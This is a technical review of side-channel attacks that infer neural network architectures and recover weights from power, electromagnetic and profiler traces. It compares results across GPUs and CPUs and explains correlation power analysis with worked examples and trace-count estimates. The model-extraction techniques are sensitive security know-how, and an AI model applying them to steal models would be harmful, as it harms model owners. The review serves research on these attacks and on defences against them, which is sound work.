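Two processor models can differ in speed many times over, while two copies of the same model usually differ by several percent. Gao and colleagues trained DeepTheft, their RAPL-based attack, on traces from an Intel Xeon W-2123, then tested it on traces from an Intel i7-4710MQ, a laptop processor. Its Levenshtein distance accuracy (LDA) fell from 99.75% to 59.83%. Further training on traces of 100 networks running on the i7 raised the LDA to 97.55%.

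Researchers use words such as "portable" for three different claims about a new device:

1. Retraining works. The attacker repeats the whole procedure on the new device, with a full set of labelled traces and a new classifier.
2. Direct transfer works. The attacker trains a classifier on one device and uses it unchanged on another.
3. Adaptation works. The attacker trains a classifier on one device, then adjusts it with a few labelled traces from the other.

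Successfully retraining an attack on a new device shows only that the device also leaks. The attacker still has to buy or rent that device and repeat the measurements and training. Direct transfer, where the attack works without retraining, is a much stronger claim because it would let someone attack a processor model they had never used.

### What changes from one model to another

A layer's running time depends mainly on how fast the processor does arithmetic and how fast it moves data. A common approximation is

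t = max(O / R, D / M)

Here O is the number of operations in the layer, R is the number of operations the processor can do per second, D is the amount of data the layer moves, and M is the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can move per second. The layer takes as long as the slower of the two activities, doing the operations or moving the data.

Suppose a convolution needs 20 billion operations and moves 0.1 GB of data, while a fully connected layer needs 1 billion operations and moves 0.2 GB. The table shows how long each would take on two hypothetical GPUs.

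| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Convolution | 4 ms | 1 ms |
| Fully connected layer | 1 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Convolution's share of the total | 80% | 67% |

The convolution runs four times as fast on GPU 2, but the fully connected layer runs only twice as fast, so stretching the whole trace by one factor cannot line up both layers. Between two GPUs of the same model, an 8% difference in clock speed changed a similar share only from 80% to 81.2%.

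The number of cores also affects the height of the trace. Maia and colleagues explain that a larger batch of images strengthens the signal only until every core is busy. A batch that fills a small GPU may leave a large one partly idle, so the same layer can appear as a plateau in one card's trace and a low bump in the other's.

A power trace can depend directly on the hardware's design. Gupta and colleagues attacked a version of the NVDLA accelerator that could apply eight kernels in parallel, so a layer with 20 kernels appeared in the trace as three blocks of 8, 8 and 4. On an accelerator that could apply 16 at once, the same layer would need only two blocks. A classifier that had learned to count blocks of eight would then estimate at most 16 kernels instead of 20.

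Power limits and sensors also differ between cards. A network that reaches the power limit on one card may stay well below it on another, and the second card's sensor may report less often or average over a longer window.

### The same layer can run different code

When a PyTorch program runs a convolution on a GPU, PyTorch passes the layer to a library such as cuDNN, NVIDIA's collection of routines for neural networks, and the library chooses among several routines that give nearly the same answer. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) recorded which routines ran when a GPU classified images with the network GoogLeNet. One convolution routine took 44% of the GPU's time, and another, based on Winograd's method, took 19%.

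Winograd's method reduces the number of multiplications. With a 3 by 3 kernel and one input channel, computing a 2 by 2 block of outputs directly takes 4 · 9 = 36 multiplications. Winograd's method first combines the inputs with one another, and the weights with one another, mostly by addition and subtraction, and then needs only 16.

An attack that infers the number of kernels from the amount of computation, as DeepTheft does, could be misled if the profiling device computes convolutions directly and the target uses Winograd's method. If running time fell in proportion to the number of multiplications, a layer with 64 kernels would look like one with about 28, which rounds to 32. Winograd's extra additions would reduce the time saved, but the estimate could still be too far off for rounding to correct.

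TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for speeding up trained networks, times alternative routines and keeps the fastest, as Horvath and colleagues describe in *BarraCUDA*. A different routine may be fastest on a different GPU. If two routines are almost equally fast, the choice could even differ between two GPUs of the same model. Some compilers also merge neighbouring layers, for example by applying an activation function inside the convolution routine, so the trace has no separate activation for a classifier to detect.

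Software can therefore change the computation itself, whereas the driver changes described earlier mostly affected the sensor's readings. Maia and colleagues treat software versions as part of a GPU's specification. In all their comparisons, they kept the same versions of the operating system, the framework and CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. They suggest using unusual software as a defence, because the attacker would have no matching training data, but they did not test this. No experiment in this section changed only the software while keeping the processor and classifier the same, so the size of the software's effect is unknown.

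### Attacks that work after retraining

Arefin and Serwadda ran their nvidia-smi attack on six GPUs from four generations. In their conference presentation, they report a separate score for each card, apparently from a classifier trained on that same card. The presentation includes no results from training on one card and testing on another. The table gives the best accuracy on each card for their test with 11 networks and assorted images. The sensor update periods are approximate and come from measurements by Yang and colleagues on cards of the same generations.

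| GPU | Generation | Rated power | Sensor update period | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1070 Ti | Pascal | 180 W | 20 ms | 95.29% |
| Tesla V100 | Volta | 250 W | 20 ms | 86.47% |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | Turing | 265 W | 100 ms | 78.24% |
| RTX 2060 Super | Turing | 175 W | 100 ms | 73.24% |
| A40 | Ampere | 300 W | 100 ms | 70.00% |
| Quadro RTX 4000 | Turing | 160 W | 100 ms | 69.71% |

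The attack worked on every card, but its accuracy varied by more than 25 percentage points. The two best results came from the two cards whose sensors probably update every 20 ms. The number of cores does not explain the difference, since the GTX 1070 Ti has 2,432 and the RTX 2060 Super has 2,176. With six cards, the two with fast sensors would take the top two places by chance one time in 15, so the evidence that sensor speed explains the difference is suggestive but not strong. Arefin and Serwadda also used four of the cards remotely, with less control over conditions.

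The choice of card seems to have mattered more than the number of candidates. On the GTX 1070 Ti, the attack picked the right network from 35 candidates 87.33% of the time, a higher rate than with 11 candidates on any of the other five cards.

Retraining also worked with the magnetic sensor. Maia and colleagues reconstructed networks on a Titan X, a GTX 1080 and a GTX 960 as well as the Titan V, and trained the copies in the same way. For six of the seven networks, every copy came within 1.7 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The copies of AlexNet scored about 3.5 points higher than the original on all four GPUs, so the attack may have made similar mistakes about that network on each GPU.

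In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues tested an attack on three of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. The attack tries to identify a network's family, such as ResNet or VGG, from memory, CPU and GPU use reported by a program called tegrastats, rather than from power traces. They call an attack portable if the whole procedure is about as successful on a new platform, so they trained a new classifier for each computer.

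| Computer | Networks in the training set | Other members of the same families |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 98.5% | 79.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | 98.9% | 95.6% |

A classifier built for the Nano could not have worked unchanged on data from the Xavier NX. It used eight seconds of data from four CPU cores, but the Xavier NX had only two cores switched on by default and ran the networks so much faster that 4.5 seconds was enough. The usefulness of each measurement also varied between devices. For networks outside the training set, GPU use alone gave 79% accuracy on the Xavier NX but only 60.6% on the TX2.

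Patwari and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the Nano with TensorFlow instead of PyTorch. A new classifier reached 99.1% on familiar networks and 94.0% on others, though the networks came from fewer families. Some networks that had run in PyTorch, including VGG16 and ResNet101, ran out of memory in TensorFlow. Changing the framework clearly changed the memory use that the attack relies on, but they do not report how well the PyTorch classifier works on TensorFlow data.

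*BarraCUDA*, which extracts weights with an electromagnetic probe, worked on GPUs from two Jetson generations. The newer GPU has eight times as many general-purpose cores and a maximum clock about a third lower. Horvath and colleagues profiled each GPU separately and expect that an attack on any other platform would also have to start with profiling.

The evidence for portability is weakest in the NVDLA experiment. Gupta and colleagues say that their attack is "portable to other hardware neural networks", but they tested it on only one type of accelerator, where their four classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on the small network LeNet. They argue that their methods for filtering and recording the signal would also suit USB-stick accelerators from Google and Intel. That makes it reasonable to try retraining the attack for those devices, but they did not test it on them. They also did not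 test the two larger versions of NVDLA, which did not fit on their FPGA.

### Using a classifier unchanged

Maia and colleagues first tested two GTX 1080 cards in computers with different processors and memory. A classifier trained on one card correctly labelled 94.5% of the readings from the other. It had much the same weak points as in the single-card test on the Titan V. For example, the F1 score for the sigmoid activation was 0.585 with two cards and 0.588 on the Titan V. This supports the expectation that an attack based on the order of layers loses little accuracy on a second copy of the same GPU.

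Changing the processor model lowered scores more. The table shows tests of classifiers on a processor model, or at least a card, that was missing from their training data. For Gao and colleagues and for O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, the comparison score comes from the training device. For Maia and colleagues, it comes from the same target after its traces were added to the training data.

| Experiment | Signal | Trained on | Tested on | Comparison score | Unchanged classifier |
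|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Power, RAPL | Xeon W-2123 | i7-4710MQ | 99.75% LDA | 59.83% LDA |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic sensor on power cable | Five other GPUs | GTX 960 | 96.5% of readings | 61.3% |
| | | | GTX 1060 | 88.6% | 77.4% |
| | | | GTX 1070 | 93.4% | 83.4% |
| | | | GTX 1080 (MSI) | 91.7% | 87.1% |
| | | | GTX 1080 (EVGA) | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| | | | GTX 1080 | 95.2% | 93.9% |
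| O’Brien Weiss and colleagues | Software profile | Quadro RTX 8000 | Tesla T4 | 100% of networks | 72.2% |
| | | Tesla T4 | Quadro RTX 8000 | Not reported | 75.0% |

Only the experiment by Gao and colleagues used power readings. Its LDA of 59.83% means about 40 corrections for every 100 layers, compared with fewer than one on the Xeon. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two processors' energy traces but do not investigate further. Software may have contributed, because the Xeon has wider vector instructions than the i7, and mathematical libraries often use different routines to exploit them.

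They also recorded one network on a rented Amazon server and inferred that DeepTheft could work there because the trace had a similar shape to the one from their own machine. But they compared the traces by eye and did not run the classifier on the server's trace, so the result on the i7 is a better guide to how well the attack would work there.

In Maia's results, accuracy was highest when the training set included similar cards. For each GTX 1080, the classifier had been trained on two other cards with the same chip, so those three results are better evidence of differences between copies than between models. The GTX 960 was the only card from an older generation, and accuracy was lowest on it by a wide margin. One card is too few to show how much a change of generation usually lowers accuracy.

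Their scores also measure accuracy on single readings, which can make a poor reconstruction look better than it is. On the i7, DeepTheft labelled 79.79% of readings correctly even though its LDA was below 60%. An attack that scores 77% or 83% on an unfamiliar GPU could therefore still get the sequence of layers badly wrong.

### A perfect score at home can hide a bad choice

*EZClone* uses NVIDIA's profiling software rather than power traces. The software reports how often each GPU routine ran and how long it took, but not when it ran. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues reduced these reports to 25 numbers and used them to identify which of the 36 image-recognition networks then available in PyTorch was running.

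Five types of classifier were right every time on the Quadro RTX 8000. On the Tesla T4, a card of the same generation, four of them were right between 33.3% and 41.7% of the time. The fifth, naive Bayes, is a simple method that treats each measurement as separate evidence, and it was right 72.2% of the time. An attacker could not have identified naive Bayes as the best choice from the first card's scores, and picking a classifier at random would give an average accuracy of 44%.

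The scores appear to come from only 36 test profiles, one for each network, so a single mistake changes a score by nearly three percentage points. All 25 numbers still existed on the T4, so many of the same routines ran on both cards, though they probably took different lengths of time. The two cards also ran different versions of CUDA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the software.

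Predictions of a network's family transferred better than predictions of the exact network. Naive Bayes chose a network from the right family 97.2% of the time in both directions. An attacker who only needs to know that the target runs some kind of ResNet may therefore do fairly well on an unfamiliar card.

A power attack would probably do worse than *EZClone*, because it has less information. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues gave a random forest only system measurements, such as power, temperature and clock speed, it was right 60.0% of the time on the card that supplied its training data, compared with 100% when it had the timings of GPU routines.

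Nearly all the networks in these experiments were designed for images, but *Energon (2025)* applies GPU power and thermal side channels to transformers. A transformer repeats a similar block of layers many times, so a classifier that misidentified one type of layer on an unfamiliar GPU could make the same mistake throughout the network.

### Adapting a classifier to the target

Gao and colleagues adapted DeepTheft to the i7 by transfer learning, which means continuing to train the existing classifier on new data. They recorded 500 traces on the i7 by running 100 known networks with images of five sizes. This was 1% of the number they had used on the Xeon, but it was enough to raise the share of correctly labelled readings to 99.07% and LDA to 97.55%.

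The old training probably still helped. When DeepTheft was trained from scratch on 500 architectures on the Xeon, its LDA was only 96.23%, even with five times as many architectures as the adaptation used. A fairer comparison would train a new classifier on the same 100 networks from the i7, but the paper does not report one.

Adaptation mainly saves the attacker time. In their clock-frequency experiment, Gao and colleagues took two weeks to record 55,760 traces. At the same rate, 500 traces would take about three hours, although a slower processor would need longer. The attacker still needs a profiling device, because adaptation requires running known networks on an i7.

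The result also leaves out two parts of a real attack. The traces for adaptation and testing apparently came from the same i7, so the experiment does not show how well a classifier adapted on one i7 works on another. Gao and colleagues also report only how well the adapted classifier found the layers, not how well it estimated their sizes. A change of processor could affect the size estimates more, because it also changes the relation between energy and computation.

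DeepTheft also had much more accuracy to regain than Grootjen's cipher attack, which retraining did not improve.

Other forms of domain adaptation use unlabelled traces from the target and adjust the classifier until it represents the two devices' traces similarly. This would suit an attacker who can record a locked product but cannot load other networks onto it. But all the target's traces would come from one network, and making them resemble the average of thousands of training networks could remove the features that distinguish that network.

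### Normalisation and larger training sets

Normalisation rescales traces to reduce the effect of differences between devices. The attacker can correct the power readings as described earlier and stretch every trace to the same length. These steps compensate for a processor that draws 20% more power throughout or runs every layer twice as fast, but not for differences that vary from layer to layer. Suppose the two imagined GPUs run a network consisting of the convolution followed by the fully connected layer, and the attacker stretches both traces to 1,000 readings. The boundary between the layers would fall at reading 800 on GPU 1 and at reading 667 on GPU 2.

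O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also normalised their measurements, but most of their classifiers still failed on the second card. Rescaling with averages from the training card does not correct a shift in the target card's measurements. To calculate equivalent averages for the target card, the attacker would have to run a range of networks on it, and could then use the same traces to adapt the classifier.

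A better classifier design may help with some timing differences. Sanjaya and colleagues describe TransNet, a transformer-based attack on ciphers that still recognises a pattern when it appears earlier or later in the trace. But it works poorly on long traces, and changing the GPU stretches and compresses patterns as well as moving them.

There is more evidence for training on several GPU models, most of it from Maia and colleagues. When they added the target card's own traces to those of the other five, the average accuracy across the six cards rose from 82.7% to 93.5%, so one classifier could evidently handle several GPU models. On the GTX 1080, it labelled 95.2% of the readings correctly, about the same as the classifier trained only on another GTX 1080.

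That improvement does not show that the classifier would work on a seventh model. Training on five newer GPUs was not enough for the GTX 960, so for an unfamiliar card, training on a closely related model seems to matter more than training on many models. In the cipher attacks, training on four copies of one microcontroller covered most of the variation among other copies. But four GPU models may differ in their number of cores, memory systems and routines, and the next model may fall outside the range they cover.

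An attacker could instead train a separate classifier for every likely processor model and load the right one. This requires only retraining, which has worked in most of the experiments, but the work grows with each new processor model and software version. An attacker who can run a program on the target can usually look up the processor's name, but one with only a sensor beside a cable may have to guess it. Maia and colleagues suggest passing the signal through the classifiers for many GPUs, but they do not test how the attacker would choose between conflicting answers.

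## Why is recovering a network's weights harder than identifying it?

An attacker who knows that a GPU is running ResNet-18 still does not know what the network was trained to do, because the architecture is public but the results of training are in the weights. Two copies of ResNet-18 with different weights perform the same operations in the same order, so an attacker can only tell them apart by the effect of the data on power, which is much smaller than the effect of the operations.

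Recovering the weights also requires far more information. Identifying one of 64 equally likely networks takes 6 bits, whereas the 550,000 16-bit weights of a small image classifier take up 8.8 million bits.

### How correlation power analysis tests a guess

A chip computes a weighted sum in steps. It starts with a running sum of zero, multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ

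Here wᵢ is a weight, xᵢ is its input and zᵢ is the running sum so far. If the attacker knows xᵢ and zᵢ, the weight is the only unknown. In correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker tries every plausible weight. For each guess, they calculate the next running sum and predict the power the chip will use to store it. They repeat this for many inputs, then choose the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measured traces.

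The attacker needs a leakage model to predict power use from a number. The Hamming weight model counts the bits set to one in the new running sum. The Hamming distance model counts the bits that flip when the new sum replaces the old one in a register, a small storage location inside the processor.

Suppose the running sum is 12, or 00001100 in binary, and the attacker is trying to tell whether a weight is 5 or 7. The table gives the predictions for three inputs.

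| Input | New sum if weight is 5 | New sum if weight is 7 | Bits set to one (5, 7) | Bits flipped (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 = 00010001 | 19 = 00010011 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 22 = 00010110 | 26 = 00011010 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 27 = 00011011 | 33 = 00100001 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 |

An input of 2 does not help the attacker distinguish the two weights, because both give the same prediction under either model. Suppose the chip's power follows the Hamming weight, and the three readings are 3.1, 2.9 and 2.2 in arbitrary units. They have a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions for a weight of 7 (3, 3, 2) and −0.95 with those for a weight of 5 (2, 3, 4), so the attacker chooses 7. Real attacks need far more traces because the noise is much larger than the signal.

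Correlation stays the same if every reading is 10 W higher or 5% larger. Constant sensor errors and power differences between chips therefore do little harm to CPA, though they can ruin identification. The attacker may still need a profiling device to find out when each running sum appears in the trace.

An attacker using correlation power analysis (CPA) has to recover weights in order. They need the first weight to calculate the running sum for the second, and the whole first layer to calculate the inputs to the next one. An error in one weight can therefore cause errors in the weights recovered after it.

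### What attackers have recovered so far

The best-known results come from electromagnetic probes. Horvath and colleagues compare nine weight-extraction attacks, including their own, only three of which measured power. All three targeted FPGAs running at 24 or 25 MHz, a small fraction of a GPU's clock speed.

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used timing and electromagnetic measurements to recover weights as well as layers. Their attacker needed no training data and only had to feed the device known random inputs, as they explain in a later summary, *SCA Strikes Back*. In the 2018 version, Batina and colleagues could estimate an unknown value to within 0.01. They also noted that an attack can reveal something about a value without recovering it exactly.

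These attacks targeted microcontrollers, which are much simpler than GPUs. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) count *CSI NN* among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small networks.

BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2025) applied the method to GPUs. It targeted EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, with random weights instead of trained ones. The attacker knew the architecture and the inputs.

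On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the attack tried about 35,000 values between −5 and 5 for each one. Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. This total is hard to interpret because elsewhere they describe extracting a single kernel, and when Qaiss and colleagues reproduced the setting, the two layers had only 1,152 weights in total.

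Each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to calculate once the traces were ready. At that rate, a network with a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines.

On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, the attack recovered 316 parameters from one layer with 8-bit integer weights, using up to 3 million traces. This GPU adds four products to the running sum in a single step. The images had one channel, so each step in the first layer involved only one unknown weight, with 256 possible values. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to guess four weights together, which gives more than four billion combinations.

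*Kraken* also used an electromagnetic probe on a Jetson Orin Nano, but targeted its Tensor Cores, circuits that speed up the matrix multiplications in large networks. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. To separate the four weights in each step, the attacker chose inputs with three of the four values set to zero. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces needed per weight, 100,000 and 300,000. One weight took just over 10,000 traces when the attack combined measurements from three moments when the GPU used it.

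An attacker can choose the inputs to the first layer directly, but the inputs to deeper layers depend on all the layers before them. Horvath and colleagues suggest solving equations to find images that produce zeros in the right places, or recording many images and keeping the useful ones. They did not show that either method works in practice.

The experiment on a language model was more limited. *Kraken* used an antenna one metre from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, with a pane of glass in between, while the GPU ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices tested, and fifth and twelfth in the other two. Without the seven known weights, the attacker could face roughly 20 trillion combinations (about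 44 bits) for every weight.

| Attack (all electromagnetic) | Hardware | Weights recovered | What the attacker knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers | A small number, from small networks | Random inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Architecture, random inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | Architecture, single-channel images |
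| *Kraken*, close to the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | 288 weights from one layer | Architecture, chosen inputs |
| *Kraken*, from a distance | RTX 4090 | One of three weights ranked first | Architecture, inputs, seven of eight weights in each sum |

Some attackers may not need every weight. Developers often adapt a public language model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Kraken* points out that an attacker who has the public model would need only the new weights. But the paper describes its long-distance attack as not yet practical.

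### Thousands of traces, even without noise

Qaiss and colleagues asked whether CPA could recover a whole trained network. Several of them had worked on BarraCUDA or *Kraken*, so some of the criticism comes from people who developed these attacks.

The simulated attacker had perfect equipment. In the noise-free tests, each trace contained the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the running sums, and the attacker did not have to position a probe or align traces. The attacker knew the architecture but had to calculate later sums from its own earlier guesses, including any wrong ones. The networks classified small colour images and used 16-bit floating-point numbers.

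For comparison, the researchers simulated the same kind of attack on the AES cipher. The table lists how many traces were needed to recover the cipher's key or to make a copy of the network that classifies images as accurately as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | One step of the cipher | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
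| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Making an exact copy was even harder, and 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network correctly. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 at rental prices.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Qaiss and colleagues say the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, but two successes and one failure are weak evidence for a precise law. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed 320,000 traces, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network.

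Weights are harder to recover than an AES key partly because a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a sum close to the correct one, and sometimes identical to it. AES scrambles its data so thoroughly that an attacker who gets a key byte even slightly wrong will predict very different values.

### How rounding makes neighbouring weights identical

A 16-bit floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and ten bits for the binary digits after the leading 1. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.0078 between 8 and 16. The processor rounds each result to the nearest value it can store.

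Suppose the running sum is 8, the input is 0.5 and the weight is 0.5, so the new sum is 8.25. The next possible weight above 0.5 is about 0.50049, which would give 8.25024, but the processor cannot store that number and rounds it to 8.25. There are 49 different weights between 0.492 and 0.508 that all give 8.25. The attacker would predict the same power draw for each of them, so this trace cannot help the attacker choose among them, however precise the measurement.

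If the running sum had been 0.125 instead, the two weights would have given 0.375 and about 0.37524. The 16-bit format can represent both, so the attacker might be able to tell the weights apart. To separate neighbouring weights, CPA therefore needs traces in which the running sum happens to be small enough.

Such traces become rarer as the sum grows. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with its immediate neighbours. For the first weight in a kernel, the multiplication alone gave identical results for about 25% of inputs. For the second weight, rounding in the addition raised this to about 50%, and for weights late in a long sum it approached 100%. When the running sum is more than about a thousand times larger than the next product, adding the product may not change the stored sum.

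Two different sums may contain the same number of ones. The Hamming distance model produced fewer of these coincidences than the Hamming weight model. With Hamming distance, 5,000 traces were enough for a working copy of the eight-layer network, whereas Hamming weight required 20,000. The hardware determines which kind of leakage is present, so the attacker cannot choose the better model.

The first weight in a kernel is hard to recover for a different reason. The running sum is still empty, so doubling the weight changes only the exponent of the result. In at least 98% of the cases that Qaiss and colleagues examined, the correct weight and the closest candidate with a different exponent had Hamming weights that differed by 0 or 1. An attacker with perfect traces can still tell the two weights apart, but a small amount of noise makes this much harder.

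### Deeper layers receive less varied data

Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares power measurements taken as the inputs change. If an input is always the same, its weight adds the same amount to every sum, and the attacker has little to compare. A cipher's data vary a great deal because they quickly come to look random. An image classifier, however, removes much of the variation in its data by the later layers, because it has to classify photographs of cats as cats even when they differ in every pixel.

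In the simulations, attacking more layers required more traces, because the method needs a layer's inputs to vary and they vary less in deep layers. Horvath and colleagues had expected otherwise, since their method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs.

Random weights make the problem worse. Qaiss and colleagues gave the eight-layer network random weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA. The numbers passing through the network grew until they exceeded the largest value a 16-bit floating-point number can hold. With PyTorch's default starting weights, they shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, even though it could recover weights much deeper in the trained network. A test on random weights is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would recover from a trained network.

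Random images are also a poor choice for the attacker. When Qaiss and colleagues replaced them with photographs like those the network was trained on, the error rate fell in nearly every layer, with the largest drops in the deeper ones.

The attacker can also choose which position in the image to use, since each weight takes part in many sums during a single run. At some positions the input is nearly always zero, because ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Qaiss and colleagues picked the position with the most varied inputs for each weight. With 40,000 traces, this method recovered a working copy of VGG-11, while an attack that used one fixed position failed.

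ReLU also makes it hard to find a weight's sign, because its outputs, which feed the next layer, are never negative. When all the inputs to a kernel are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every running sum, but the number of bits that flip from one sum to the next stays almost the same. In the eight-layer network, the attack sometimes recovered the weights for a whole class of images with their signs reversed, so the copy consistently got that class wrong. The attacker could detect and correct the mistake with a few labelled images, but deeper networks needed a more complicated check between layers.

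### What happens at realistic noise levels

Qaiss and colleagues then added normally distributed noise to the traces. Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 4 typically shifts a reading by as much as four extra bits would. With this much noise, recovering a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as without noise. It took about 400,000 when σ was 8, and even 800,000 were not enough when σ was 16.

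The noise in a real attack may be far greater. To estimate it, Qaiss and colleagues simulated BarraCUDA with 12.24 million traces, random weights and random inputs. As in the original experiment, they supplied the correct earlier weights and inputs at every step so one mistake could not cause another. With σ at 850, the simulation recovered 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second, consistent with BarraCUDA's results.

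The researchers kept the same noise and number of traces but switched to a trained network, EfficientNet-B0, with ordinary images. The attacker now had to rely on its own earlier guesses. It exactly recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights (about 293 of 864) and 1.74% of the second layer's (about 5 of 288). The result for the first layer of the eight-layer network was similar, at 38.3%.

The comparison introduced trained weights and ordinary images and removed access to the correct earlier weights, all at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. But it does show that BarraCUDA's success rate depended heavily on favourable conditions. An attacker who already had the correct earlier weights would not need to extract them.

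A rough calculation shows why a σ of 850 is so difficult. In a uniformly random 16-bit value, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between a correct prediction and the readings is therefore

ρ = 2 / √(2² + 850²) ≈ 0.00235

A correlation measured from n traces has a random error of about 1/√n, so the gap between two unrelated guesses has an error of about √(2/n). For the correct guess to beat one particular wrong guess 99.99% of the time, ρ has to be about 3.72 times this error. Solving for n gives

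n ≈ 28 / ρ²

or about 5 million traces. The correct weight also has to beat about 35,000 other candidates. Keeping the chance that any of them wins to about 1% raises the 28 in the formula to 50, and the total to about 9 million traces.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that wrong guesses lead to unrelated predictions. If the predictions for two weights have a correlation of r, the attacker needs 28 / (ρ²(1 − r)) traces to tell them apart. That is 50 million traces when r is 0.9 and 500 million when r is 0.99. Rounding pushes r towards 1 for neighbouring weights, so 12.24 million traces may be plenty for some weights and far too few for others.

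### When an imperfect copy is enough

A copy of a neural network can work as well as the original even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. This is why Qaiss and colleagues could make working copies with far fewer traces than exact copies would have required.

Small errors often disappear as data pass through the network. For example, ReLU turns both −3 and −2.9 into zero, so an error that changes one into the other disappears. Rounding has a similar effect, so although it prevents the attacker from finding the exact weight, it also makes the exact weight less important. In one test that changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the later running sums were identical to the originals within a few steps.

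Approximate copies can also help an attacker fool the original network. Adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them, are easiest to make with a copy of the target. Copies made from 5,000 noise-free traces under the Hamming distance model worked about as well for this as the original weights.

An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train new ones to replace the rest. In noise-free tests on all three networks, this took less training data than starting from scratch, and the resulting networks were better for making adversarial examples. The attacker can also tell roughly where to stop, because once extraction begins to fail, the best guess no longer stands out clearly from the others.

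These benefits depend on recovering at least some layers well. In the EfficientNet-B0 test, about two thirds of the first layer's weights were wrong. The score counts only exact matches, so some of those weights may have been close enough to be useful. But almost none of the second layer's weights were right, so the attacker would probably have little more than a rough version of the first layer to build on.

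### Limits of the simulation

The simulated attacker used only one running sum for each weight, but each weight in the first convolution of the small network described at the start is used in 1,024 multiplications. If each multiplication leaked separately and equally well, the attacker could combine the leaks and might need only about 5,000 traces instead of 5 million. Real GPUs perform many of these multiplications at once, and a probe in one position detects only some of them. Still, *Kraken* benefited from combining just two or three, so a better attack might need far fewer traces than Qaiss and colleagues estimate.

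Integer weights may also be easier to extract, because adding integers does not involve the same rounding. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point weights, whereas *Kraken* and part of *BarraCUDA* targeted 8-bit integers. An 8-bit weight also has fewer possible values to test, which helps if the attacker can separate weights that contribute to the same sum.

In other ways, the simulation makes the attack look easier than it is. In the simulation, the hardware follows the leakage model exactly and every trace lines up. A real attacker would also have to recover the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, but the simulation leaves them out. The largest network tested had 21 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

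The noise estimate is also uncertain, because Qaiss and colleagues inferred it from the success rate of one electromagnetic attack. BarraCUDA's probe sat between two capacitors in the Jetson Nano's power-supply circuit, so its signal may have resembled a power measurement. But Horvath and colleagues needed at least 5 billion readings a second to see any leakage. An oscilloscope connected to a shunt could record at that speed, although the supply wiring might smooth out the signal first. RAPL and nvidia-smi are millions of times slower, so an attacker could not use them for this kind of attack on a GPU.

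## How far do the tests resemble an attack on a real system?

Most of the experiments described so far ran one network at a time on a machine running little else. The researchers knew the batch size, chose the inputs, and could see where each run began and ended. Some newer work makes similar assumptions. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, the attacker knows the architecture, submits the inputs and owns a second board with the same hardware as the target. Sanjaya and colleagues sort power attacks along six dimensions, such as the hardware and the method of analysis, but none covers how closely a test resembles a deployed system.

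### Shared servers and merged requests

A server with many customers rarely processes one request at a time. Language-model servers use continuous batching, adding and removing requests at every step (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). The batch size therefore keeps changing, and power changes with it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites tests on NVIDIA H100 servers in which larger training batches significantly altered power and energy use.

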